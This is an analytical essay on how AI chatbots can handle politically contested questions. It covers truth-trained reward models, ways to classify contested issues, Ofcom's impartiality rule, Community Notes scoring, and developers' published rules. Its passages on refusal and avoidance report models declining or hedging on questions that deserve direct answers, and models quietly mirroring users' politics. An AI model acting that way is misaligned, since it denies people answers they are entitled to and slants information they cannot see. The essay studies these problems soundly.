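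*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that giving false claims equal weight can make a model look more neutral but makes it less honest. That is right about claims that evidence can settle. The essay also calls neutrality in training neither feasible nor desirable, which does not follow, because a model can correct a false claim about election fraud without deciding how much inconvenience voters should accept for secure elections. The essay's main factual examples are denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness, which it associates with the far right, so readers can conclude little from them about subjects where the evidence is mixed or favours conservatives.

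### Scoring models trained on truth

The essay also cites the 2024 experiment in which Fulay and colleagues trained scoring models to prefer true statements and found that most of the models also preferred left-leaning statements. The essay suggests a reason, which is that accepting the scientific consensus on climate and public health matches the liberal position, but the experiment's details give that explanation little support.

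Fulay and colleagues started with three raw models from the Pythia family, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights, all tiny by current standards. They trained each model separately on four sets of true and false statements. One covered people and things described in Wikipedia, one covered science, one contained questions designed to draw false answers from LLMs, and one had 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that LLMs had written. They then tested the models on pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, which was told to keep each pair similar in style and length, and found that larger models usually leaned further left.

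The researchers removed political content before training, which made up about 2 percent of one set and less than 1 percent of the others. The removed content included 35 science examples about climate change, so the models did not learn the liberal position on climate from those. The researchers also checked for quirks of style with a very simple model that tracked only short runs of words. It reproduced the slant only for the facts that LLMs had written.

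The results by topic also fit the consensus explanation poorly. In the researchers' statistical analysis of the truth-trained models, the left lean was especially strong on labour unions, even though no scientific consensus settles whether unions deserve support. It was not especially strong on climate change, where it should have been if scientific consensus were the cause.

Ceron and colleagues later found that The Pile, the dataset used to pre-train Pythia, leaned furthest left of the pre-training collections they examined. The scoring models may therefore have started with a slant that the truth training did not remove.

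Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, showed that scoring models can inherit values from the models they are built on. They compared scoring models built on Google's Gemma with ones built on Meta's Llama. In scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one rated versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers traced such differences back to the raw models. Because they measured whether models favoured words about personal achievement or about relationships, their results support the inheritance of values in general but not of a party's views.

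The effect of size does not seem to depend on truth training either. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared popular LLMs with the positions of German parties and found that larger models leaned more strongly toward left-wing parties. Larger models may absorb more of the slant in their training text, but the study does not establish that.

The test statements could also be part of the cause. If GPT-3.5 worded left-leaning views more like textbook facts, a model trained to reward facts would score them higher, and the check on short runs of words might miss it. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that statements written by an LLM can carry its biases. Using statements written by committed supporters of each side would help rule this out. Researchers could also separate the effect of truth training from that of the raw model by repeating the training on models whose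 original text leaned right and seeing whether they moved left.

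## Deciding which questions are politically contested

A designer who wants to hold both sides to the same standard of evidence first has to decide which questions have more than one side. People argue about both "Who won the 2020 presidential election?" and "Should abortion be legal?", but only the first has an answer in the public record. A chatbot that treats the two questions alike will either cast doubt on the election result or present one position on abortion as correct.

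Who won an election is not a politically contested question, even if many people argue about it, because evidence settles it. Whether slavery is wrong is not contested either, because almost nobody defends slavery, even though no experiment could prove it wrong.

### How to sort a question

A question can be about politics without being contested. For example, anyone can look up which party controls the Senate. Under the labelling rules in *Whose Side Are You On?*, a politician's post is likewise not controversial merely because it mentions a party or a political event, but one disputed statement makes the whole post controversial. That second rule is reasonable for labelling posts, but a designer who applied it to questions would end up balancing facts with opposing views because they appeared next to a disputed claim.

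Designers should split a question into the claims its answer depends on and ask what could settle each one. Records, measurements or experiments can settle some claims, while others depend on how much weight a person gives to liberty, fairness or cost. If a factual claim has strong evidence, the chatbot can state it. If the evidence is thin or conflicting, the chatbot should describe the uncertainty, which is different from reporting what each party believes. For a claim about values, the designer has to check whether people actually disagree about it. A question is established if all the important claims are, and contested if its answer depends almost entirely on disputed values, but most policy questions are mixed.

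Developers' published rules distinguish contested questions from settled ones, but only roughly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, from the evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, models should generally give context without taking a stance, but they should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Neither passage specifies how much agreement counts as a consensus. OpenAI also wants models to give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", but these two criteria can conflict. For example, many people believe that Trump won the 2020 election, although there is very little evidence that he did.

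Nobody can classify every possible question in advance, so the model usually decides whether a question is contested as it answers. Researchers sometimes leave that decision to a model too. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write 2,000 questions about "politically or culturally contested issues in the United States". The prompt defined left-leaning and right-leaning wording but not "contested", so the model's learned understanding of that word shaped which questions it wrote.

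Tests of bias also depend on how questions are sorted into contested and settled. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* penalizes one-sided coverage where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". A grader who wrongly thinks a settled question has two legitimate answers will mark an accurate reply as biased.

### The harm from each mistake

Treating a settled question as open produces false balance, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists as a form of bias that favours the fringe view by making it look as sound as the consensus. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), false balance often comes from an honest wish to be fair, which interest groups can exploit. It quotes a tobacco executive who called doubt "the best means of competing with the body of fact". Cigarette makers only needed the public to think that the link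 between smoking and cancer was still in dispute. The same work cites research in which false claims swayed people even when presented with a fact-check, so a chatbot can't fully repair false balance by adding a correction at the end.

The opposite mistake is false certainty. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes one form of it, in which a writer favours a partisan view by presenting it as common sense or universally accepted without evidence that it is. Factual claims can also be treated with false certainty. In early 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made, then dropped the rule that May because investigations into the virus's origin were continuing. People whose posts had been removed had a new reason to distrust the company's other corrections, including accurate ones.

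When a designer is unsure which mistake is more likely, the chatbot can describe the evidence directly. A sentence such as "Most studies find a small effect, but two large ones find none" is useful to a reader whether or not the question counts as settled.

### Four questions

**Who won the 2020 US presidential election?** Joe Biden won, by 306 electoral votes to 232. The states certified their results, Congress counted the votes, and courts rejected nearly all the lawsuits that challenged them. The question is politically difficult because many Republicans have told pollsters that Biden did not win legitimately, and Trump, whose administration now buys the chatbots, has long disputed the result. The executive order's truth-seeking principle supports saying that Biden won, even though an official might call that answer partisan. The chatbot can also report that many people doubt the result.

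Small changes in wording can affect whether a question is politically contested. "Was the 2020 election fair?" could refer to the count, to late changes in the rules on postal voting or to news coverage, and whether the last two were fair depends partly on what fairness requires. "Why did Trump win in 2020?" falsely assumes that he won. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false premises.

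Humans are warming the climate, a finding the United Nations' climate panel called unequivocal in 2021. The panel was less sure how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius. A chatbot should report that range as scientific uncertainty, rather than present the low end as the Republican answer and the high end as the Democratic one.

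**Is a carbon tax good policy?** A carbon tax is a charge on carbon dioxide from burning fuel. This question and the next are both mixed.

**Should abortion be legal?** Here the disputed values carry most of the weight, though the debate also involves facts.

| Question | Part | Kind | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Does it reduce emissions? | Fact, well supported | State that it does, and that the amount depends on the rate |
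| Carbon tax | Who bears the cost? | Fact, depends on the design | Explain that energy takes a larger share of poorer households' income, and that rebates can offset this |
| Carbon tax | Would factories move abroad? | Fact, less certain | Describe the evidence and its limits |
| Carbon tax | How much should people pay now to protect later generations? | Value | Leave open |
| Abortion | What does the law in a given state allow? | Fact, on the record | State it, with the date |
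| Abortion | How risky is a legal abortion for the woman? | Fact, well supported | State that serious complications are rare |
| Abortion | When can a fetus feel pain? | Fact, disputed by some researchers | Give the main view, the dissent and the reasons |
| Abortion | What moral status does a fetus have? | Value | Leave open |
| Abortion | When may the state override a woman's decision? | Value | Leave open |

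Facts can change minds about a carbon tax. Someone who opposes it because it hurts the poor might support a version with generous rebates. Findings about abortion are less likely to change minds, because that dispute is mostly about values (the two value rows in the table).

A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* argues that models should explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgments instead of presenting "both sides". This is good advice for most entries in the table, but the two can't always be cleanly separated. Stray and colleagues point out that learning what a policy does can change what people value.

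Some numbers also depend on a value judgment. To compare the cost of a carbon tax today with the damage it prevents later, economists use a discount rate, which gives harm less weight the further in the future it occurs. At 1 percent a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $370 today. At 3 percent, it counts as about $52. Economists can use interest rates as a partial guide, but the choice of discount rate also depends on how much people today owe to people not yet born. A chatbot that says a carbon tax "costs more than it saves" has therefore taken a side on that question, and readers may not be able to tell. It should state the discount rate along with the result.

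The designer also has to define the sides of the abortion debate carefully. Stray and colleagues divided people into those who wanted abortion legal in all or most cases and those who wanted it illegal in all or most cases, but a person who would allow it for the first 15 weeks and rarely afterwards might not fit either group.

### Britain's due impartiality rule

British broadcasters have worked for decades under a rule that makes balance depend on the subject. Parliament requires "due impartiality", and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. *Section five* of Ofcom's broadcasting code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". Broadcasters therefore do not have to divide time equally or include every argument. In a 2023 letter to the Daily Telegraph, Ofcom wrote that due impartiality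 does not mean "neutral" and is not a "mathematical construct". The Broadcasting Act 1990 made regulators state that it does not require "detachment from fundamental democratic principles".

The code separates the question of whether a subject is politically controversial from the question of how much weight each view deserves. A subject is controversial if politicians, industry or the media are debating it, so an editor can decide that without judging who is right. On major controversies, broadcasters must include a wide range of significant views, give each "due weight", and not misrepresent facts. Climate change can therefore count as controversial because politicians argue about it, and a broadcaster can still give very little time to people who deny that humans contribute to it. A chatbot that only labels subjects as contested or not contested cannot make that distinction.

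Two features of the British rule fit chatbots less well. First, broadcasters can often achieve balance over a linked series of programmes, but a person may ask a chatbot one question and never return. Second, according to Ofcom's *Guidance notes section five* (2025), the right approach can vary with what the audience expects and how clearly the programme signals its approach. Designers usually know what users expect of a benefits chatbot, but often don't know what they expect of a general assistant.

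The word "due" in "due impartiality" leaves the hardest judgment, how much weight a view deserves, to the broadcaster, and Ofcom may later disagree. A company that doesn't want to make that judgment, or doesn't trust a government to make it, can try to use a procedure instead.

### Poll thresholds

The simplest procedure is to count opinions, treating a question as contested if, for example, at least 30 percent of Democrats hold the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans hold the right-leaning one. An answer that only 10 percent of Republicans support would not meet this threshold, even if someone had labelled it the conservative position. This prevents a chatbot from attributing fringe ideas to a whole party. A stricter rule could require both answers to have support within both parties, but it would exclude the most polarized questions, where users probably need balance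 most.

Polls show whether people disagree but not whether they have good reason to. Because so many Republicans doubt that Biden won in 2020, a 30 percent threshold could well classify the result as an open question. Designers should therefore first set aside the parts of a question that evidence can settle, then apply the threshold only to the parts that depend on values.

Someone still has to choose the 30 percent figure, and that choice can also change how slanted a model looks in tests. The pollsters' wording matters a great deal on some questions. Support for a carbon tax, for example, may depend on whether the question mentions rebates. The designer also has to choose which country to poll. Tax-funded health care for everyone divides American parties much more than British ones, so a company that polls only Americans will present it to British users as contested when few of them are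 debating it.

A rule based on parties can also miss disputes that don't follow party lines. Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether people were otherwise liberal or conservative. They suggest using data to find contested issues, such as survey questions whose answers cluster at two extremes, or legislators' votes. That would reduce the designer's influence over the list of issues but give some to whoever wrote the survey.

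### Expert consensus and balanced panels

Expert consensus is a test of whether the evidence settles a claim, which polls cannot show. It works well for human-caused warming, because the relevant experts are easy to identify and overwhelmingly agree. It works less well when experts agree about a question that mixes facts and values. In 2019, more than 3,500 American economists signed a statement recommending a carbon tax as the most cost-effective way to cut emissions. Economists have special knowledge of cost-effectiveness, but not of how much a commuter should pay to protect people who will live in 2150. A chatbot can therefore report their view on cost-effectiveness without treating the question of how much to pay as settled.

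The designer still has to decide who counts as an expert and how much dissent a consensus can contain. Economists, energy engineers and people who have run a carbon tax might give different answers about its effects. Conservatives who think that universities lean left may reject the procedure altogether, and an official who shares that view could call a chatbot's reliance on academic consensus ideological.

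A panel with equal numbers from each party avoids some of that distrust. Its members could read the evidence on a claim and vote on whether the claim is settled. The chatbot would state it plainly only if majorities of both parties' members agreed that it was. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which small, politically balanced groups rated the accuracy of headlines. Their ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true or false.

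That is encouraging, but judging a headline is easier than judging a body of research. Wojcik and colleagues also cite work in which professionals outperformed even well-informed amateurs. Using fact-checkers as the standard also assumes they are right, but about 70 percent of Republicans in one survey thought they favour one side. A panel's organizers decide what its members read, whether independents get seats, and what happens when the two halves disagree. If disagreement automatically makes a question open, either party can prevent any question from being treated as settled by refusing to agree.

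### Asking the public about a model's rules

A developer can also ask people to judge answers and then revise its general rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts on subjective matters. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on the principle of objectivity, while disagreements were mainly in areas such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. People may find it easier to support objectivity in general than to accept a particular answer as objective.

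The exercise gave the public some influence but left OpenAI with most of the decisions. The company chose the prompts and wrote or generated the answers. It recruited only people who could read English, about a third of them in the United States. Staff adopted some proposed changes, deferred others and rejected a few, after considering risks such as mass manipulation that the company had not asked participants to weigh. OpenAI did not go back to the participants to check whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It acknowledged most of these limits, including that so much automation may weaken the result's legitimacy.

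A larger survey would not resolve whose views should count. Even if a majority across 19 countries considered gun ownership a settled matter, an American gun owner would have no reason to agree that it is.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X, uses a different kind of vote. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. X, then called Twitter, launched the system in 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since started similar programmes.

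In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The model predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general tendency of users to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is. The two *f* numbers represent the user's and the note's viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have different signs. Any helpfulness these terms don't explain goes into i_n, the note's score. The model infers viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, without data on which party a user supports, and the plus and minus signs have no fixed political meaning.

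Suppose ten equally generous people rate two notes. Eight have a viewpoint of +1, two have a viewpoint of −1, and μ is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the eight users at +1 | 8 | 6 |
| Helpful ratings from the two users at −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of all ratings that are helpful | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Note's viewpoint, f_n | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Note's score, i_n | 0.2 | 0.575 |

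A simple vote would rank the notes equally. For Note A, the average rating is 1 in the large group and 0 in the small one. Subtracting μ leaves 0.7 and −0.3, and the score is the midpoint, 0.2. For Note B, the averages are 0.75 and 1. Subtracting μ leaves 0.45 and 0.7, so the score is 0.575. Using the midpoint gives the two users at −1 as much combined weight as the eight at +1. A note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear publicly, so X would show Note B and not Note A.

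The real calculation estimates all the numbers together and adds penalties that keep them small. The penalty on the note's score was five times the penalty on viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so the model attributed ratings to viewpoint as far as it could before raising a note's score. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw the selected notes were about 26 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats and almost half of Republicans found the notes helpful. An earlier rule, which required only 84 percent helpful ratings, chose notes that Republicans liked noticeably less.

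The method is often slow and can be manipulated. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, report that agreement often comes too late to stop a false post from spreading. The model also treats new users as politically neutral until it has enough of their ratings, which newcomers with an agenda can exploit. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to users whose ratings track a note's quality once the effect of viewpoint is removed. In their tests, this achieved the same accuracy with 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day.

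A developer could adapt the method behind X's Community Notes by having people rate draft statements such as "Joe Biden won the 2020 election". If people who usually disagree both accept a statement, the chatbot can probably assert it without seeming partisan. But a lack of agreement would not show that the statement is doubtful, since one side may reject something true. The developer would also have to choose the raters, the question they answer and how much agreement to require. X asks raters whether a note is helpful rather than whether it is true.

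### Using the procedures in order

These procedures work better in sequence than as alternatives. For a carbon tax, the designer could rely on research and expert agreement for its effect on emissions, then use a poll to check whether the parties divide over who should pay. People from both sides could then review the wording for unfair descriptions. Bringing them in last would keep them from deciding whether the tax reduces emissions.

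The designer should publish the sorting rule and explain how it handles difficult cases, such as the discount rate. A written rule lets an official or a user object to a specific choice, and it helps a developer use the executive order's disclosure exception. That exception would not excuse false balance about the 2020 result, however.

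## Ways to answer a contested question

Once a designer has classed a question as contested, the chatbot can decline to answer, give only facts, set out the main positions with their best arguments, attribute each claim to the people who make it, argue the side the user asked for, or state a view and label it as a view. Executive Order 14319 does not specify which of these to use, and some people will object to any of them.

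One contested question is whether the Supreme Court should overturn *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 ruling that the government may not stop corporations and unions from spending money independently of campaigns to support or oppose candidates. People disagree about the ruling mostly because they weigh free speech and political equality differently. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test that included a question about it. OpenAI's model answered in favour of overturning the ruling, while Google's and Anthropic's presented views on both sides.

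### Six answers about Citizens United

| Form | Specimen answer |
|---|---|
| Decline | "I don't discuss whether courts should overturn their rulings. The Federal Election Commission's website explains the current rules on campaign spending." |
| Facts only | "The Court decided *Citizens United* by five votes to four. Corporations still may not give money directly to federal candidates. A later Supreme Court decision or a constitutional amendment could reverse the ruling." |
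| Main positions | "Opponents argue that unlimited spending gives rich companies and donors far more influence than ordinary voters, and that politicians come to depend on them. Supporters argue that reaching a large audience costs money, so limiting spending limits speech, and that officials should not decide who may criticize them before an election." |
| Attributed claims | "Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that government may not suppress political speech because the speaker is a corporation. Justice Stevens wrote in dissent that the ruling threatened the integrity of elected institutions." |
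| The side the user asked for | "A nurse in this town can spare fifty dollars for her candidate. A company can spend fifty million to beat that candidate. The Court opened that gap, and the Court should close it." |
| A labelled view | "My view is that the Court should keep the ruling, because I worry more about officials limiting criticism than about unequal spending. That is a value judgment, and many informed people disagree." |

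A model can decline to answer, which Fisher and colleagues call refusal. The order's wording probably permits this, since it requires a model to be truthful when responding to factual prompts but doesn't require it to respond to every prompt. The model has to decline evenly, however. A chatbot that discusses calls to overturn rulings that liberals dislike, but not rulings that conservatives dislike, shows bias through its refusals. Many users find refusals patronizing, and Fisher and colleagues warn that they can do harm, for example by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights. Declining suits a narrow product, such as a benefits chatbot, which can respond to a question about campaign finance with just a link.

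Giving only facts is close to the technique Fisher and colleagues call avoidance, in which the model gives a related reply without answering the question. The order permits this if the facts are accurate, but a user who asked what the Court should do may find the answer evasive. Facts can also suggest a view. In Fisher and colleagues' example, someone asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model gives the current share, which may look like an endorsement. The vote count in the *Citizens United* specimen could similarly make the ruling look weak.

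For most general-purpose chatbots, the best default is to set out the main positions, because this answers the question as far as a nonpartisan tool can. Fisher and colleagues call this approach reasonable pluralism. The order permits it as long as the chatbot doesn't present false claims as sound ones. Some users will complain that the answer is long, and others that one of the positions doesn't deserve to be included. When OpenAI revised its rules to avoid anything that resembled a political stance, The A.V. Club objected in *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* that the change was a political stance too.

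A chatbot that routinely sets out several positions can also give weak claims equal space. In the Post's test, Gemini offered both sides on whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and no other model made a case for conquest. Fisher and colleagues found a similar problem when they turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has since replaced, gave several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of them and avoided another 16.7 percent. In the researchers' own judgment, all of these questions deserved a direct answer. A balanced discussion of whether slavery should be legal, for example, seems to offer users little.

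Even a short answer can present both sides of a contested question. The Post limited answers to 30 words, and an Anthropic spokesperson objected that Claude normally has more space for context. But a balanced answer about *Citizens United* fits within that limit: "Opponents say Citizens United lets wealthy interests dominate elections. Supporters say limits on spending restrict political speech. Overturning it would take a new Supreme Court ruling or a constitutional amendment."

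Attributing claims is a stricter version of the same technique. Readers can check whether Stevens wrote what the chatbot reports, whatever they think of his argument. The order permits accurate attribution, but the designer has to choose sources of similar standing for each side. An answer that quotes a Supreme Court justice for one position and an angry radio host for the other is accurate but unfair. A majority opinion and a dissent make a good pair because justices of equal standing wrote them. The chatbot should also correct any false claim it attributes to someone. If a senator misstated what the ruling allows, the chatbot should report the claim and add what the ruling allows.

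A labelled view is an example of what Fisher and colleagues call output transparency. It satisfies users who want a straight answer, and it is more honest than an unlabelled view. But people who disagree with the view will ask why a government chatbot has opinions, and undecided users may be swayed despite the label. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when they knew about the bias.

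### What counts as a user's request

The order's ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments, as printed in the Federal Register, exempts judgments "prompted by" the user. The speech about the nurse is exempt because the user chose its thesis. Suppose instead that the user asks only what *Citizens United* decided, and the chatbot explains the ruling and adds, unasked, that the Court should overturn it. The developer has broken the ban if it trained or instructed the model to add that opinion and did not disclose this. An unplanned addition could still count against a contractor under the Department of Energy's clause.

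A designer can check where a thesis comes from by reversing the request, in this case by asking for a speech that defends the ruling. The thesis comes from the user if the chatbot writes that speech, and from the model if the chatbot again argues for overturning the ruling or writes a defence that concedes the main point.

Direct questions are harder because a person who asks "Should the Court overturn *Citizens United*?" has requested a judgment without specifying which one. The order exempts "those judgments" that are "prompted by" the user, which more naturally means the particular judgment in the answer, and here the model supplied it. A developer could still argue that the question prompted whatever verdict the model gave. The developer could also argue that an openly labelled view is "readily accessible" because the user can see it. That argument has some force, since the order elsewhere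 treats transparency as a way to comply. But it would also let a vendor sell an agency a chatbot that openly endorses one party's candidates, which is hard to reconcile with "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A labelled view is therefore the riskiest of the six forms for a federal contractor.

Other users build a judgment into the question, such as "Why has *Citizens United* ruined American elections?" The user has asked for the critics' case, so the chatbot can reasonably begin with it. It should not adopt the word "ruined", and it should mention that others dispute the premise. This matches OpenAI's test for bias, which, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, checks whether models express political opinions as their own, amplify a user's emotional political language or cover a contested topic from one side. The article also notes that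 OpenAI never defines bias.

A request for a speech against the ruling does not cover insults about the justices who supported it or praise for a party that wants to reverse it. The exemption also does not excuse false statements in a factual briefing that the user wants slanted. An invented spending figure in a speech would embarrass the staff member who delivered it.

### Equal help for both sides

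The exemption would be of little use to conservatives if a chatbot wrote excellent speeches for liberals and poor ones for them. A second user might ask for a speech in favour of the *Citizens United* ruling. The case is named after a group that made a critical film about Hillary Clinton. An equally good opening would be: "A group of citizens made a film about a woman who wanted to be president. Federal law kept them from offering it on television before the primaries. Whose film is next?"

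Both speeches start with ordinary people, use short sentences and end by putting pressure on the listener. If the chatbot had instead defended the ruling with a paragraph on the doctrine of corporate personhood, the user who asked for that defence would have received a weaker speech. Equal treatment in tone therefore means comparable warmth, humour and conviction.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) illustrates unequal length with a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other. Word counts need not match exactly, because one argument may take longer to explain. Refusals are easier to compare, unless they are partial. If two users ask for speeches on opposing sides, and a chatbot writes the first but offers "a balanced overview instead" of the second, it has still refused the second request.

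A caveat such as "Critics note that this argument has weaknesses" looks responsible, but it is unfair if a model adds it to a speech for one side and not to the matching speech for the other. Anthropic's test measures how often answers acknowledge the opposing view, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of its answers. Without a breakdown by side, such a figure can't show equal treatment, because a model could attach all its caveats to conservative requests. The simplest rule for a speech is to leave caveats out of the text and put any factual warning in a separate note, using the same threshold for both sides.

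Anthropic also compares the strength of the evidence in the two answers. That works for *Citizens United*, where both sides have serious arguments. When the evidence favours one side, a model can make the two answers equally strong only by inventing evidence for the weaker case or withholding it from the stronger one. A better standard requires the model to put equal effort into both answers, looking for the best available evidence for each user without misrepresenting it.

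Some developers also limit how much persuasion a user may request. Anthropic has trained Claude on a set of character traits, one of which is to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. This seems to conflict with its rule that Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic calls these traits experimental and regularly revises them, and it has since been more permissive about campaigns. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests, and lists creating campaign content among the legitimate ones. Anthropic still forbids deceptive campaigns and fake personas.

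The order has no such limit, so a vendor that refuses to write thousands of messages tailored to individual voters is applying its own rule. That rule is compatible with neutrality if it applies equally to every campaign. The vendor should define what it forbids by method, such as impersonation or mass targeting, because under a ban on "divisive" content someone would have to decide whose message is divisive.

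### What developers' rules tell models to do

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes the principle of treating different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigor. Claude should avoid unsolicited opinions and loaded terms, and describe each position well enough that the people who hold it would recognize and support the description, a standard Anthropic calls the Ideological Turing Test. Anthropic also trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and not to offer its opinion on subjects such as abortion and gun control. It would be out of character for Claude to give its own view on *Citizens United*, even labelled as such, but not to describe the competing positions or write a speech on request.

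OpenAI makes objectivity the default and gives users more explicit power to depart from it. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 version of the company's rules, says that by default models should assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. The rules also bar models from helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints* reported that under the rules, models should not avoid subjects when doing so widely could "shut out some viewpoints from public life". A chatbot that always declined to discuss *Citizens United* would fit poorly with that rule.

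OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the spec organizes its rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Telling a user what to think about a court ruling would serve that value badly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the political defaults have probably not changed much.

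The other large American developers have said less publicly. A Google spokesperson told the Post that Gemini "is designed to provide balanced responses that don't favor ...", and Gemini gave both left and right positions in more than 90 percent of its answers. In the system prompt it published for Llama 4 in 2025, Meta told the model not to refuse political requests, but Llama 4 refused 9 percent of the requests in Anthropic's test that year, the highest rate among six models. xAI's published 2025 prompt for Grok 4 let the model ignore a user who tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question. OpenAI's rules, by contrast, let the user choose the perspective.

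A model's answers can differ greatly from its developer's stated aims. Musk has promoted Grok as "truth-seeking" and opposed to "woke" AI. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but it gave answers with only left-leaning arguments more often still. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, despite the company's commitment to objectivity. OpenAI told the Post that it could not reproduce the findings.

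*SpecEval* (2025) tested for such gaps by turning developers' rules into 2,360 prompts and using models to judge whether 16 models' responses followed the rules. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions but worse at avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79 percent of the time on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's 84 percent of the time. Developers have since replaced both models, but a buyer should still ask for evidence that a model follows its developer's written rules.

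### When a chatbot knows the user's politics

Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, which makes it easier for them to drift toward a user's views. Timoneda's finding that Claude took positions on abortion mainly with strongly conservative users suggests that models may do this without being instructed to. Fisher and colleagues discuss two opposite policies, uniform neutrality, in which the model gives everyone much the same answer, and reflective neutrality, in which it mirrors each user's bias. Mirroring means the developer doesn't have to choose one slant for everybody, but users may never hear the best argument against their own view.

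The order does not state whether a fact remembered about a user can prompt a judgment. Suppose a user mentioned last month that she used to organize for a union, and today she asks about *Citizens United*. The chatbot can use the memory to explain that the ruling also freed unions to spend on elections, which she may not know. If it leaves out the free-speech argument because the memory suggests she would dislike it, it has made a political judgment that she did not request and probably cannot see.

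OpenAI's October 2025 rules made a useful distinction between two kinds of default (OpenAI, 2025). Cues such as a user's history could override a "guideline", but only an explicit instruction could override a "user-level" default. Objectivity was a user-level default in the version that Mowshowitz reviewed in February 2025. A user could therefore ask for a conservative answer, but a chatbot that merely inferred that the user was conservative should not switch to one. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision kept the distinction. The new version also has several pages on using context, which instruct the model to adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request.

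A designer can apply the same rule by letting memory affect examples, reading level and local information, but not the conclusion or the choice of arguments. Designers also need to check the effects of style settings. OpenAI says ChatGPT users can adjust its warmth and tone, and a warmer chatbot may be less likely to tell users that their opponents have a point.

### Controls that leave the choice to users

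In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that the real solution was personalization because people disagree about what "neutral" means. The order's exemption supports this approach, since a user who selects a viewpoint has prompted it.

A viewpoint setting could offer "main positions", "case for", "case against" and "facts only" on any contested question. These options are safer than "liberal" and "conservative" because the developer doesn't have to decide what a conservative thinks about campaign finance. The product should start with "main positions", show the active setting beside each answer and reset it when the conversation ends. Otherwise, someone who chose "case against" to prepare for a debate might get one-sided answers for months. The facts should stay the same under every setting.

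OpenAI's 2025 rules may complicate such a feature in ChatGPT itself. Under those rules, customization and personalization in the company's own products should never override principles above the guideline level, and Mowshowitz found this group of commitments unchanged in 2026. On a strict reading, ChatGPT could write the case against *Citizens United* when asked but could not offer a lasting partisan mode. An integrator has more freedom, because OpenAI encourages but does not require outside developers to follow those commitments. Anthropic also lets customers who build on Claude configure it with their own values, within its usage policy. A federal contractor that uses this freedom to remove the developer's even-handedness will have to answer for that deliberate choice.

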